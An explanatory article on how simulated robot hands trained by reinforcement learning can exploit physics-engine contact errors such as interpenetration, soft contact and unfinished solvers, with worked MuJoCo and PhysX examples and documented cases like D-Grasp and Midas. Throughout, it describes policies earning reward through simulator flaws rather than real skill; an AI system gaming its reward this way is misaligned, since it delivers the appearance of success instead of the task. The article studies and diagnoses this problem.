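# Contact and interpenetration exploits in simulated dexterous in-hand manipulation

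## What does a robot hand learn in simulation, and when is it exploiting contact errors?

In robot learning, a contact exploit is a behaviour that works in a physics simulator only because the simulator computes touch incorrectly. Robot hands are especially prone to contact exploits because they do all their work by touching things. Many hands learn in simulation to turn an object with their fingers while holding it, which is called in-hand manipulation. The simulators let a finger sink slightly into the object, which is called interpenetration, and only approximate the contact forces. A hand that relies on these errors may lose its grip on a real object.

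### Turning a cube

In the best-known version of the task, a robot hand turns a cube on its palm to a target orientation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI described this version in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) and called their system Dactyl. It uses a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The hand succeeds when the cube comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target. A new target then appears, and the trial continues until the cube falls, 80 seconds pass without a success, or the hand has reached 50 targets.

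The program that moves the hand is a policy, a trained network that turns observations into commands for the joints. About twelve times a second, Dactyl's policy takes in the positions of the fingertips and the cube, together with the rotation that remains, and puts out changes of joint angle. It acquires the skill by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. One attempt, from laying down the cube to the drop or the time limit, is an episode. At each step the training program pays out a reward, a number that rises with success. For Dactyl the reward is the angle by which the step brought the cube nearer its target, with a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for a drop. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

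R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

This sum depends only on the cube's orientation and whether the cube has fallen, not on how the fingers turned it. A motion that no real hand could perform therefore scores as high as a realistic one, provided the simulator allows it.

A physics simulator uses the current positions, speeds and motor commands to compute where everything will be a few milliseconds later. It also holds exact values for things a real robot cannot sense reliably or at all, such as the cube's velocity, its mass and the forces at each contact. Researchers call this information privileged state. Dactyl's policy did not use it, but a second network, used only during training to estimate future rewards, received the velocities of the cube and the joints.

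The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) calls this the performance gap and writes it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return of the policy π. It reserves "reality gap" for the underlying differences between simulation and the real world, such as wrong friction or a missing delay. A policy that is robust to these differences can perform well on the robot despite a large reality gap.

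Domain randomization is the usual way to get that robustness. The policy trains in many simulations, each with physical parameters, such as friction, mass and the size of the cube, drawn at random from set ranges. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real hand.

### Why training happens in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a physical hand can give. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), learning the cube task directly on a robot would take years of experience. In simulation, 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips gathered about one hundred years of experience in 50 hours. Most of that went into coping with randomized physics, since about three simulated years were enough without it. Real hands also break, and Andrychowicz and colleagues counted hardware breakage among their main difficulties even though they used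 the robot only for testing. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later cube-turning project, also did all its training in simulation because learning requires so many samples.

OpenAI called its simulation a coarse approximation of the robot. The simulator could not represent the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons that pull the joints, and the company described contact forces as notoriously hard to reproduce. Because a hand moves an object only through contact, it learns its skill from one of the least reliable parts of the simulation.

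*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, October 2026) surveys 113 papers that train or evaluate a policy for a multi-fingered hand, and 54 of them use reinforcement learning in simulation. Most of those train in Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of simulated hands at once on a graphics chip. In 23 of the 113, a policy trained on privileged state teaches a second policy that receives only camera and joint-sensor data. The cube remains the benchmark for this kind of training, and later projects have kept or tightened OpenAI's 0.4-radian tolerance.

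Recent work has shifted towards training hands on human demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot remotely. Abuelsamen sorted the papers by year and counted 13 simulation-trained methods and 4 demonstration-trained ones in 2023, then 15 and 18 in 2024. Demonstration-trained work made up 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 and 8 of the 13 found so far from 2026. The sample favours English-language preprints, but the change is large.

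A policy fitted only to recordings of real motion has no simulated reward to exploit. But some projects train policies by reinforcement learning in simulation and use recordings of them as demonstrations for another policy. A grip that works only because of contact errors could then pass to the second policy through its training data.

### How optimization finds a simulator's mistakes

Training searches a vast range of behaviours for the ones that score best, and the simulator supplies the score. Where the simulator is too generous, the search has a reason to go there. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, described one form of this effect mathematically under the name simulation optimization bias. Suppose a researcher draws n simulators with random physical parameters ξ and picks the policy parameters θ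 with the highest average score Ĵₙ across them. Then

E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the highest score any policy gets on the n simulators, averaged over possible draws. The second is the highest score any policy could get over the whole range of parameters. The first is too high on average because the winning policy fits the quirks of the simulators drawn. The overestimate shrinks with more simulators.

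The inequality applies to parameters that vary from draw to draw, such as mass. Averaging does not correct an error that all the simulators share. A contact rule that lets fingers sink into cubes would usually be a shared error, because randomization normally changes the numbers the rule uses but not the rule itself.

A walking robot provides a clear case without any contact trick. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studied neural-network simulators fitted to 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contained no falls. Policies trained inside the simplest of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes outside them. The paper also tested the suspected error directly. Given true histories that led up to a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. This test ties the policies' failure to the simulators' inability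 to predict most falls, which the 80 falls alone could not do.

Work on robot arms raises the same concern for contact. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an arm to fit pegs into holes. They regarded some overlap between parts as unavoidable in simulations with heavy contact, and warned that a policy can exploit the faulty collisions to gain reward. In evaluation, they therefore also counted successes separately for episodes in which the overlap stayed below set depths, the strictest being half a millimetre. Such a limit excludes suspicious successes but doesn't show whether the overlap caused them.

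### A test for contact exploits

Researchers have to change the simulator to determine whether a behaviour is a contact exploit. It is one if it raises simulated reward and stops succeeding when they correct the contact error and hold everything else fixed. A contact error is a response that no pair of real surfaces could produce, such as a rigid finger passing into a rigid cube. A friction value set somewhat too high is not a contact error, because a real cube could have that friction.

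*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to simulated robots with grippers. In the main example, a robot sets a can down inside a basket. The physics engine registers an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall, although the two are not touching, and throws the can out at several metres per second. The researchers recorded every physics step, replayed each episode exactly, and reran it after changing only the cap on the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart.

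On five container tasks, one policy had 59 episodes with an ejection or a similar artefact. With the cap, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. The cap changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artefact. The ten lost successes had depended on a contact error, since a can that flies out of the basket may land back in it. But they were more likely luck than exploits, because the benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, had the same ejections.

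When Zhou and colleagues left the cap on for entire new episodes, success on one task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of its 20 earlier episodes had contained an artefact. The cap had also interfered with contacts that the task needed. A more precise repair, to the collision-detection threshold that produced the false overlap, barely changed the success rate on 39 other tasks (719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 before). A lower score after a correction is therefore evidence of an exploit only if the correction does not disrupt valid contacts.

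For the cube, the test would run a trained policy under both the original contact model and a corrected one, with the same starting positions, targets, masses and friction. Replaying recorded commands would work only over short stretches, because the policy reacts to the cube many times a second and the old commands no longer suit the cube's position once it has moved differently. The test would therefore need fresh runs as well as replays, along with control episodes in which the error never arose.

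### Harmless overlap, ordinary mismatch and exploits

Overlap between simulated objects often has no effect on the result. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms, place objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep. The simulator pushes the objects out, and they come to rest before the robot acts. The tested policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began with this overlap and in 94.8% of the others.

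Overlap during a success is more suspicious, but it too can be harmless. *Midas* (2022) introduces a simulator built to prevent intersections and compares it with Bullet, an older physics engine. In many of the successes of the policy trained in Bullet, the object visibly cut into its container. The images show this overlap but not whether the policy would have failed without it.

An ordinary modelling mismatch is a difference between simulation and reality that hurts the policy on the robot but did not help it in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw real trials fail because an edge of the object caught in a screw hole on the hand. Their simulated hand had no screw holes, so the policy had never encountered this obstacle. The omission made the simulated task easier but gave the policy no other advantage.

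In a hypothetical contact exploit, the thumb and little finger press on opposite faces of the cube and sink a few millimetres into them. The forces the simulator applies to separate the bodies trap the cube between the fingertips, and the policy learns to turn it while it is clamped there. Abuelsamen cites a related observation from D-Grasp, a paper on simulated grasping, that hand poses which deeply overlap an object can raise the success rate because the object becomes entangled in the hand and cannot fall.

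With motion tracking, Dactyl's policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the real hand. This gap alone doesn't show whether the policy exploited contact errors. Its grips may have been sound, but soft fingertips and slack tendons on the real hand may have spoiled their timing. Alternatively, a contact error may have held the cube in place in simulation, while the real cube slid out. Watching the robot may not settle the matter either. The most common failure Andrychowicz and colleagues saw was dropping the cube while the wrist tilted downward, which could result from a poorly modelled wrist or from a grip that had never had to hold the cube by friction alone.

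The two explanations do predict different results in a corrected simulator:

| Case | Original simulator | After correcting the contact error | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless overlap | High score | About the same | No loss from the overlap |
| Ordinary mismatch | High score | About the same | Lower score |
| Contact exploit | High score | Score falls | Lower score |

If the policy relied on the clamp, its simulated score drops once the fingers can no longer sink in. If the fault was in the tendon model, the policy still reaches about 50 targets after the contact correction, and its score drops only when someone adds realistic tendons. A policy can also have both faults, in which case each correction would account for part of the loss.

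## How can a simulated finger sink into an object?

A simulated fingertip can sink into a cube because the simulator usually checks for contact only once per time step, and because its contact forces may be soft by design or only partly computed. The overlap may disappear after a step or two, or last as long as the hand grips the cube.

A simulator's physics engine is the program that computes motion and contact. OpenAI trained Dactyl in MuJoCo, an engine built for robotics. Isaac Gym runs on Nvidia's PhysX, which began as an engine for games. The two engines treat contact differently, so a grip can overlap the cube for different reasons in each.

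### One step of the simulation

Each step begins with collision detection, which compares the shapes of nearby bodies and lists the pairs that touch or nearly touch. For each pair, it computes a distance φ, positive for a gap and negative for an overlap. Constraint assembly then turns the list into conditions on the motion, such as that two surfaces may not move any closer together. The solver searches for contact forces that meet all the conditions at once. Integration then uses these forces to update each body's velocity and moves the body by its new velocity times the length of the step, Δt.

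Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, survey the rules that engines use for the forces. The ideal rule for rigid bodies is the Signorini condition. With λ for the force that pushes two surfaces apart, it reads

φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and φλ = 0.

In ideal rigid contact, the surfaces never overlap, and they can only push each other apart while they touch. Coulomb's law adds friction, a sideways force of at most μλ, where μ is the friction coefficient and λ is the normal force.

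The Signorini condition is awkward to compute with because it gives no formula for the force. The force is zero when there is a gap, but at φ = 0 it can take any value, depending on the other forces on the two bodies. Engines therefore relax the condition or apply it to velocities instead of positions. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that an engine that works in fixed steps can't avoid some overlap unless it corrects the positions afterwards, and the extra collision checks for this take a lot of computation.

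### Shapes that collide and shapes on the screen

Some apparent overlap exists only in the rendered image, because an engine usually computes contact with simpler shapes than the ones it displays. MuJoCo draws a mesh as the user supplied it but computes contact with the mesh's convex hull, the shape that tight shrink-wrap would form around it. In Abuelsamen's example of a hollow object, the hull invisibly fills the hollow, so a fingertip stops in what looks like empty air.

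The drawn surfaces can also overlap while the collision shapes only touch, for example when a modeller represents a fingertip by a capsule slightly thinner than the drawn finger. A picture of a finger inside a cube is therefore weak evidence of a contact error, and one without visible overlap doesn't rule an error out. In MuJoCo, the user normally has to split an object into several convex pieces to represent a hollow properly. Abuelsamen notes that Isaac Lab uses a newer version of PhysX than its predecessor, Isaac Gym, and can compute contact with non-convex rigid bodies through a distance field, a map of how far each point lies from the surface.

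Collision detection can also skip a pair of shapes. By default, MuJoCo skips pairs on the same body or on a body and its direct parent, such as two neighbouring segments of a finger, and users can exclude more pairs. The shapes in a skipped pair pass through each other without any contact force.

Even a correctly detected contact loses some detail, because MuJoCo represents contact by points. A soft fingertip pressed flat against an object's face may be reduced to one or a few points, and ordinary friction at a single point cannot resist twisting about it. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, recommends adding an optional twisting friction for soft fingers and reports that this can make simulated grasps much more stable.

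### Overlap from speed

Suppose a fingertip moves at 0.2 metres per second towards a cube and is a hair's breadth away when the engine checks for contact. If the engine lists no contact, nothing slows the finger during the step. According to Abuelsamen, the Shadow Hand task in Isaac Gym uses a physics step of 1/120 second. In that time the fingertip travels

v Δt = 0.2 × 1/120 ≈ 0.0017 metres,

so it can end the step up to 1.7 millimetres inside the cube.

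The next check detects the overlap. A condition on velocities alone would stop the finger from sinking deeper but would not push it back out, so many engines add a correction to the target velocity. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the Baumgarte correction, which requires the surfaces to separate at a speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. The overlap then shrinks over the following steps.

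Not every engine has this error. Dojo, which Abuelsamen cites, applies the no-overlap condition to the positions at the end of each time step. In its published tests, a robot's feet stayed above the floor at every time step length tried.

### Overlap from soft contact

MuJoCo allows overlap by design. It chooses the contact forces f by solving

minimize ½ λᵀ(A + R)λ + λᵀ(a_u − a_r) over all λ that friction permits.

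A describes how strongly each contact force accelerates the contact points. The term a_u is the acceleration these points would have without contact forces, and a_r is a target acceleration that would remove the overlap. R makes the contact soft, and MuJoCo does not allow R = 0, which would make it rigid.

For a contact that is pressing, the solution satisfies

R f = a_r − a_c,

where a_c is the acceleration that actually results. At rest a_c is zero. The contact can then push only if a_r is positive, and a_r is positive at rest only if the surfaces overlap. A steady grip in MuJoCo therefore always has some depth.

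The target acceleration comes from a virtual spring and damper:

a_r = −b v − k r.

Here r is the distance between the surfaces, negative in overlap, and v is its rate of change. The softness depends on the impedance d, a number between 0 and 1:

R = Â (1 − d)/d.

Â is an estimate of the inverse of the mass that the contact force has to move. An impedance close to 1 makes the contact nearly rigid.

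Users control d, k and b through two settings. The first, solimp, holds five numbers that define the impedance. The defaults (0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2) raise d from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at a depth of one millimetre, with the last two numbers shaping the curve in between. The second setting, solref, holds a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ, by default 0.02 seconds and 1. T governs how quickly the contact removes an overlap, and ζ = 1 makes it do so without bouncing. The modelling guide of MuJoCo converts them as follows, with d_w for the impedance at full depth (0.95 by default):

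b = 2/(d_w T) and k = d/(d_w² T² ζ²).

#### A worked example

Two fingertips press on opposite faces of a 100-gram cube with the same force F. Gravity is off, each fingertip touches the cube at one point, and MuJoCo uses its elliptic friction model, which treats normal and sideways forces separately. T is 0.02 seconds, ζ is 1, and d is 0.95 at every depth. The fingers are so much heavier than the cube that only the cube's mass m matters, so Â = 1/m.

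At rest the velocity and acceleration are zero and each contact carries the force F. The equations above then reduce to

depth = (1 − d) (F/m) T² ζ².

For F = 1 newton, this gives 0.05 × 10 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 metres, or 0.2 millimetres. For F = 10 newtons, it gives 2 millimetres at each face, so the two fingertips are 4 millimetres closer together than the cube's width should allow.

| Case | Depth at 1 N | Depth at 10 N |
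|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 mm | 2 mm |
| Cube of 50 grams | 0.4 mm | 4 mm |
| Each fingertip also acts like a mass of 100 grams | 0.4 mm | 4 mm |
| T = 0.01 seconds | 0.05 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Default solimp, with d rising from 0.9 to 0.95 | about 0.4 mm | 2 mm |

In MuJoCo, a cube resting on the palm sinks by 0.05 × 9.81 × 0.0004 metres, about 0.2 millimetres, whatever it weighs, because gravity accelerates all bodies equally. MuJoCo's documentation describes the resting depth under a constant load as independent of mass, but this doesn't hold for a finger that presses with a fixed force. The finger would accelerate a light cube more than a heavy one, so the light cube ends up with the deeper overlap.

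#### Is the softness realistic?

Engineers disagree about whether this softness is a flaw. MuJoCo's developers argue that a soft model can be closer to reality than a rigid one, because all real materials deform and the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft. Le Lidec and colleagues counter that MuJoCo sets R to make the problem easier to solve, and they call this a "numerical trick" that makes the physics less accurate.

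The worked example supports Le Lidec and colleagues on this point. A real rubber fingertip pressed with 10 newtons flattens by the same amount whether the cube weighs 50 grams or 100, but in MuJoCo the finger sinks twice as far into the lighter cube. A user can still choose T and d to match a measured fingertip on one particular object, but the default values do not represent any material.

Friction is soft too, and here the error makes holding harder. In the sideways directions MuJoCo has a damper but no spring, so a sticking contact under a constant load creeps. Switch gravity on in the example and let each fingertip carry half the cube's weight. The same equations then give a sliding speed of

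(1 − d) (g/2) (T/2) = 0.05 × 4.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0025 metres per second.

The cube creeps down by 2.5 millimetres per second, no matter how hard the fingers squeeze. MuJoCo has an optional extra solver pass that suppresses this creep, but according to its documentation, the pass can make scenes with many interacting contacts unstable.

A sliding contact has the opposite error from a resting one. Le Lidec and colleagues show that MuJoCo's type of model can produce force across a small gap, equal to the friction coefficient times the time step times the sliding speed. With a friction coefficient of 1, a 2-millisecond step and a sliding speed of 0.1 metres per second, the gap is 0.2 millimetres. In their test, a cube sliding across a plane began to bounce.

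MuJoCo also limits how stiff a contact can be. In its standard modes, T must be at least twice the time step, because a stiffer spring could make the simulation unstable. A mode added in September 2026 removes this limit by computing the spring's effect at the end of the step, though its developers still describe it as subject to change.

### Overlap from an unfinished calculation

The contacts on a cube depend on each other, since pushing the cube away from the thumb presses it against the index finger. Many engines handle this with a method called projected Gauss-Seidel. It adjusts the force at each contact in turn, based on the current forces at the others, and repeats these sweeps until the error is small or it reaches a set limit on the number of sweeps.

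A simple case shows how much the masses matter. Take a cube of mass m between two fingertips that each act like a mass M, with no friction and rigid contacts. Each sweep leaves roughly a fraction

(M/(M + m))²

of the error in the forces. If fingertips and cube all weigh 100 grams, a quarter of the error survives each sweep and the method converges quickly. If each fingertip acts like a mass of 1 kilogram, 83% survives, and after eight sweeps more than a fifth of the original error is still there. When the forces start from zero they also stay too weak throughout. The fingers keep some of their approach speed, and integration turns it into overlap.

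Engines reduce the problem by starting each step's force calculation from the forces of the previous step. This helps most in a steady grip, where the forces change little, and less while fingers let go of the cube and take hold elsewhere.

Le Lidec and colleagues tested an extreme mass ratio, a million to one, by stacking a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. Methods that solve for one contact at a time failed to converge within 10,000 iterations and violated the contact conditions, while methods that solve for all contacts together could handle the stack. Every method's errors shrank as the masses became more equal. The mass ratio between a robot hand and a toy cube is far smaller, but real-time simulation doesn't have time for 10,000 iterations.

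MuJoCo's default solver belongs to the more robust group. It applies Newton's method to all contacts together and, according to its documentation, usually needs about five iterations and rarely more than twenty. The solver usually stops early, so its answer can still be incomplete. An optional check recomputes the forces from the resulting motion and records any discrepancy.

Fast motion, soft contacts and a solver that stops before it converges can all contribute to the same overlap. In the papers Abuelsamen surveyed, nobody had measured which matters most in a grasp.

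### How PhysX treats the same grip

PhysX's ordinary contacts are rigid, so a perfect solution would leave no unintended overlap between the fingers and the pinched cube, whether the fingers pressed with 1 newton or 10. In practice, the depth of the overlap depends on how early the engine detects the contact, how close the solver gets to that solution, and how fast it is allowed to push the bodies apart.

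Every shape in PhysX has a contact offset. The engine creates a contact when the distance between two shapes falls below the sum of their contact offsets, which happens before they touch. The contact then limits their approach speed so that they can do no more than close the remaining gap within the step. If the offsets add up to 4 millimetres and the step is 1/120 second, a fingertip has to approach at more than 0.48 metres per second to cross that distance between two checks. The engine creates a contact for any slower fingertip before it reaches the surface.

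A second setting, the rest offset, determines where the shapes settle. They come to rest exactly touching if their rest offsets sum to zero, with a visible gap if the sum is positive, and overlapping if it is negative. PhysX treats this overlap as correct. MuJoCo has a comparable setting, the margin, which shifts the distance at which contact forces begin. A negative margin shrinks the collision shape.

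PhysX solves for the forces by Gauss-Seidel sweeps. The variant that Isaac Gym uses divides each time step into smaller ones and advances through them as it sweeps. Users set the number of position iterations and the number of velocity iterations. Position iterations compute forces that stop bodies from approaching each other and push overlapping bodies apart, and too few of them can leave bodies overlapping. Velocity iterations follow without the push, so that the speed added to remove an overlap does not remain as real motion. If there are too few velocity iterations, the bodies can fly apart.

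The maximum depenetration velocity limits the speed that the engine can add to separate overlapping bodies. Removing a 2-millimetre overlap in one step of 1/120 second requires 0.24 metres per second, and removing 20 millimetres requires 2.4 metres per second. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a can left its basket at a speed of this order. A low limit prevents such ejections but lets overlap last longer. At 0.05 metres per second, removing a 2-millimetre overlap takes 40 milliseconds, or almost five steps, and fingers that keep squeezing can push back in during that time.

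| | MuJoCo | PhysX with rigid contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in a steady grip if the solver finishes | Grows with the force | Set by the rest offset, zero by default |
| Settings with most influence on depth | solref and solimp | Contact offset, iteration counts, maximum depenetration velocity |
| Default method | All contacts together | One contact at a time |
| Typical effect of stopping early | Small, since few iterations suffice | Remaining approach speed, worst for light objects |

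The engines also model friction differently. PhysX replaces the round friction cone of Coulomb's law with a pyramid, which makes friction stronger in some directions than others. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a cube straight ahead under this type of model, it drifted to one side. MuJoCo also uses a pyramid by default but offers an elliptic model.

You can no longer tell from a simulator's name which of these errors it makes. Isaac Lab can run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and Abuelsamen urges authors to report the engine and solver along with the simulator. Other engines have also adopted MuJoCo's rules. Newton, an engine with several interchangeable solvers, converts its own stiffness and damping into solref when it runs MuJoCo's solver, according to its *MuJoCo Integration*. If either value is zero or negative, it sets solref to 0.02 seconds and 1. Genesis, another recent engine,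 follows MuJoCo's convention for solref and solimp, according to its *Rigid constraint model*. The worked example should therefore hold approximately in both engines.

### Why a grasp is harder to simulate than walking

A walking robot makes and breaks a few contacts with ground that doesn't move, while a hand maintains many contacts at once, most of them close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen contrasts in-hand manipulation with the walking tests of Le Lidec and colleagues, where the choice of contact model hardly changed how well a four-legged robot kept its speed on flat ground. Differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain.

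Several lasting contacts make the contact forces ambiguous in a way that a single contact doesn't. A cube lying on a table touches it at four corners, and each corner can carry force in three directions. That makes twelve unknown force components for a body that can move in only six ways (three directions and three rotations), so many combinations of forces produce the same motion, and the solver has to select one.

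Le Lidec and colleagues examined this choice by pulling a simulated cube along a plane with a steadily growing force. The cube stuck for about a quarter of a second, then slid. The pull had no sideways part, so the corners needed no sideways friction, but solvers that treat one contact at a time still produced sideways forces that opposed each other and stretched the cube. These jamming forces disappeared once the cube slid with projected Gauss-Seidel, but persisted during sliding with the method of RaiSim, an engine popular for walking robots. A solver that handled all contacts together avoided them.

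In this test, the jamming forces cancelled out and did not change the cube's motion or hold it in place any longer than correct friction would have. They matter more when the simulation uses the forces directly, as in a simulated touch sensor or a reward for gripping, because a real sensor might measure different values. Le Lidec and colleagues tested their own implementations of each method, including RaiSim's closed-source one, with a cube on a plane instead of a hand. Their result applies to types of solver, and the size of the effect in a simulated grasp is unknown.

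In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared physics engines on identical models. They built an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom, modelled on the Shadow Hand. Simple springs and dampers, set to a clenched fist, closed the fingers around a capsule, and the arm then swung around. For each engine, they looked for the longest time step at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end.

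| Engine | Longest step that kept the capsule in the hand |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |

The longest time step tested was 512 times the shortest. In all four engines, the hand held the capsule when the step was small enough, so the grip should work under each engine's contact model. Erez and colleagues wrote that at longer steps the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model which can no longer hold the object". The test shows how sensitive a grasp is to the time step, but it didn't measure overlap or look for grips that false contact had improved.

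The ranking of the engines is less certain than the finding about sensitivity. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, and they left open whether better tuning would help the other engines. They tested only time steps that differed by factors of two, and used only spheres and capsules for the colliding parts. MuJoCo's built-in joint controller also handled damping implicitly, which is more stable than the explicit damping in the controllers they wrote for ODE and Bullet. Some of the dropped capsules may therefore have been caused by unstable joints rather than poor contact simulation.

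Some outside support for the finding on ODE comes from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which teams used ODE to simulate a humanoid robot. Erez and colleagues report that the simulation was barely usable for at least six of the programme's nine months, and that grasping with a many-jointed hand caused trouble for even longer. They doubted that ODE could hold a grasp at time steps much above one millisecond, even with an improved damping method the organizers added.

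The PhysX result is harder to apply to current work. Isaac Gym's step of 1/120 second is about four times PhysX's 2-millisecond limit in this test, which dates from around 2015. Nvidia has since added the solver that divides each step into smaller ones, so the old limit is weak evidence of whether Isaac Gym's hands can hold an object at 1/120 second.

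## How could a policy profit from false contact, and which cases are documented?

False contact helps a policy when it turns the object towards its target or keeps the object from falling. In the clearest documented case, a two-jaw gripper learned to press down through rigid objects. For hands with several fingers, researchers have recorded simulator faults and static hand poses that hold an object by overlapping it. None of the cases below is a controlled demonstration that a trained hand relied on false contact.

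Ordinary rewards, like Dactyl's, leave room for these exploits. Abuelsamen compared 21 methods for turning objects in the hand and found none whose reward penalized overlap. Five kinds of exploit are possible in principle:

| Exploit | Error it needs | In a recording | On a real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding by sinking in | Deep overlap, or a finger that passes through a thin wall | A finger inside the object, which stays put even when the grip loosens | The finger stops at the surface and the object slips |
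| Impossible grip force | Motors or friction stronger than the real ones | An ordinary-looking pinch, with excessive torques or friction in the log | The motor stalls or the object slides |
| Resting on jamming forces | A solver that adds opposing forces | An object that sits still in a loose gap | The object slides out |
| Riding the depenetration push | Overlap that the engine removes quickly | A jump within a frame or two, faster than any finger moved | The object moves no faster than the finger pushes it |
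| Gripping false geometry | Collision shapes that differ from the real ones | A finger that presses on empty space or passes through its neighbour | The finger misses, or two fingers collide |

### Holding an object by sinking into it

Shallow overlap gives a grip no extra strength. In the MuJoCo example above, a finger that presses with 10 newtons sinks 2 millimetres into the cube, but the friction limit still depends on the 10 newtons. A real finger pressing equally hard on the same surface would hold the cube just as well.

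The policy gains an advantage when a finger sinks so far into the cube that the force separating them changes direction. Engines usually push overlapping bodies apart along the shortest way out. A fingertip just inside a side face is pushed straight back through that face, but for one buried near the cube's lower edge, the shortest way out may be through the bottom. The engine then pushes the cube up and the finger down, so the cube rests on the finger without needing friction. If dropping the cube is penalized, the policy has a reason to keep the finger there.

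*Midas* describes a simpler case, a test in Bullet in which a gripper picked up a cup with walls about 2 millimetres thick. One jaw went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck on the gripper after the jaws opened. The test used fixed motor commands, not a policy, but a policy rewarded for holding the cup would have earned reward by repeating the motion.

The best evidence from a many-fingered hand is in the appendix of *D-Grasp* (2021), which simulates human hands holding household objects. One baseline placed the hand directly in a recorded grasp and let a simple controller hold the pose. A second baseline did the same after moving the finger joints to the nearest points on the object's surface. Joints lie inside the finger, so this probably pushed part of each finger into the object. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in the hand for five seconds without other support.

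| Object | Recorded grasp | Adjusted grasp | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 50% (5.8 cm³) | 100% (13.4 cm³) | 50% (1.6 cm³) |
| Mug | 50% (3.0 cm³) | 100% (9.1 cm³) | 83% (1.3 cm³) |
| Bleach bottle | 40% (10.4 cm³) | 80% (15.4 cm³) | 60% (2.1 cm³) |
| Pitcher | 50% (7.8 cm³) | 50% (25.5 cm³) | 50% (3.1 cm³) |
| Soup can | 50% (3.3 cm³) | 25% (7.6 cm³) | 25% (1.0 cm³) |
| Average of 20 objects | 35% (4.4 cm³) | 50% (9.7 cm³) | 63% (1.8 cm³) |

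The figures in brackets give the volume of overlap. *D-Grasp* attributes the high scores for the bowl and the bleach bottle to objects becoming entangled in the hand. The pitcher and the soup can also had more overlap after the adjustment but scored no better, so overlap doesn't always hold an object. The adjustment may have improved some grasps without relying on overlap, by closing gaps between finger and object. Many of the rates are multiples of a fifth or a sixth, which suggests that only a few grasps were tested per object.

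These entangled hands were fixed poses. The learned policy had the least overlap and the highest average success, so the table shows that a false hold is possible, but not that a policy learns to use one during training.

People who build grasp datasets already guard against this kind of hold. *DexGraspNet* (2022) tests each grasp in Isaac Gym under gravity from six directions and also rejects any grasp with more than 1 millimetre of overlap. *Dexonomy* (2025) uses MuJoCo and sets the limit at 1 centimetre, on the grounds that deeper overlap may keep the object from moving. Neither filter measures how many false grasps would pass without it.

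*Intersection-free Robot Manipulation with Soft-Rigid Coupled Incremental Potential Contact* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes an image of an Isaac Gym hand penetrating a bowl. However, correct grasps can also show overlap. In *Human Universal Grasping* (2026), correct human grasps of a pillow overlap its rigid simulated model almost completely, because the real pillow deforms.

### Grip that the hardware could not supply

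Two fingertips can hold a cube by friction alone if

2μF ≥ mg,

where μ is the friction coefficient, F the force of each finger and mg the cube's weight. A 100-gram cube weighs about 1 newton. With μ = 0.5, each finger has to press with about 1 newton. With 20 newtons per finger, a friction coefficient of 0.025 is enough, which is close to no friction at all. A simulated motor without a realistic torque limit can therefore rescue almost any pinch, and so can excessive friction.

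Training can push a policy towards forces that the real motors can't produce, because effort doesn't lower the reward unless the reward includes a penalty for it. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) varied the penalty on motor energy while training a hand to turn one object. The policy learned fastest with no penalty, and more slowly as the penalty grew. This shows that training favors effort, but not that the policy used forces beyond the real motors' limits.

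Most of these errors lie in the motor model or the choice of friction value, so correcting the contact model would not expose them. An exception is the pyramid that some engines use instead of the friction cone. If an engine limits friction to μF separately in each of two sideways directions, friction along the diagonal can reach √2 μF, about 41% more than Coulomb's law allows. A policy could gain from this by holding the cube so that its weight pulls along the diagonal, though nobody appears to have reported a policy that does this.

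*Closing the Reality Gap* (ByteDance, 2026) makes the broadest claim of this kind. It says that grasping policies frequently exploit simulated physics, typically unrealistic friction, and learn precarious two-finger pinches that fail on hardware. The paper presents this as a general pattern rather than a measured case. The researchers had the simulated hand catch falling objects instead of picking them up from a table, which they expected to favour grasps that enclose the object.

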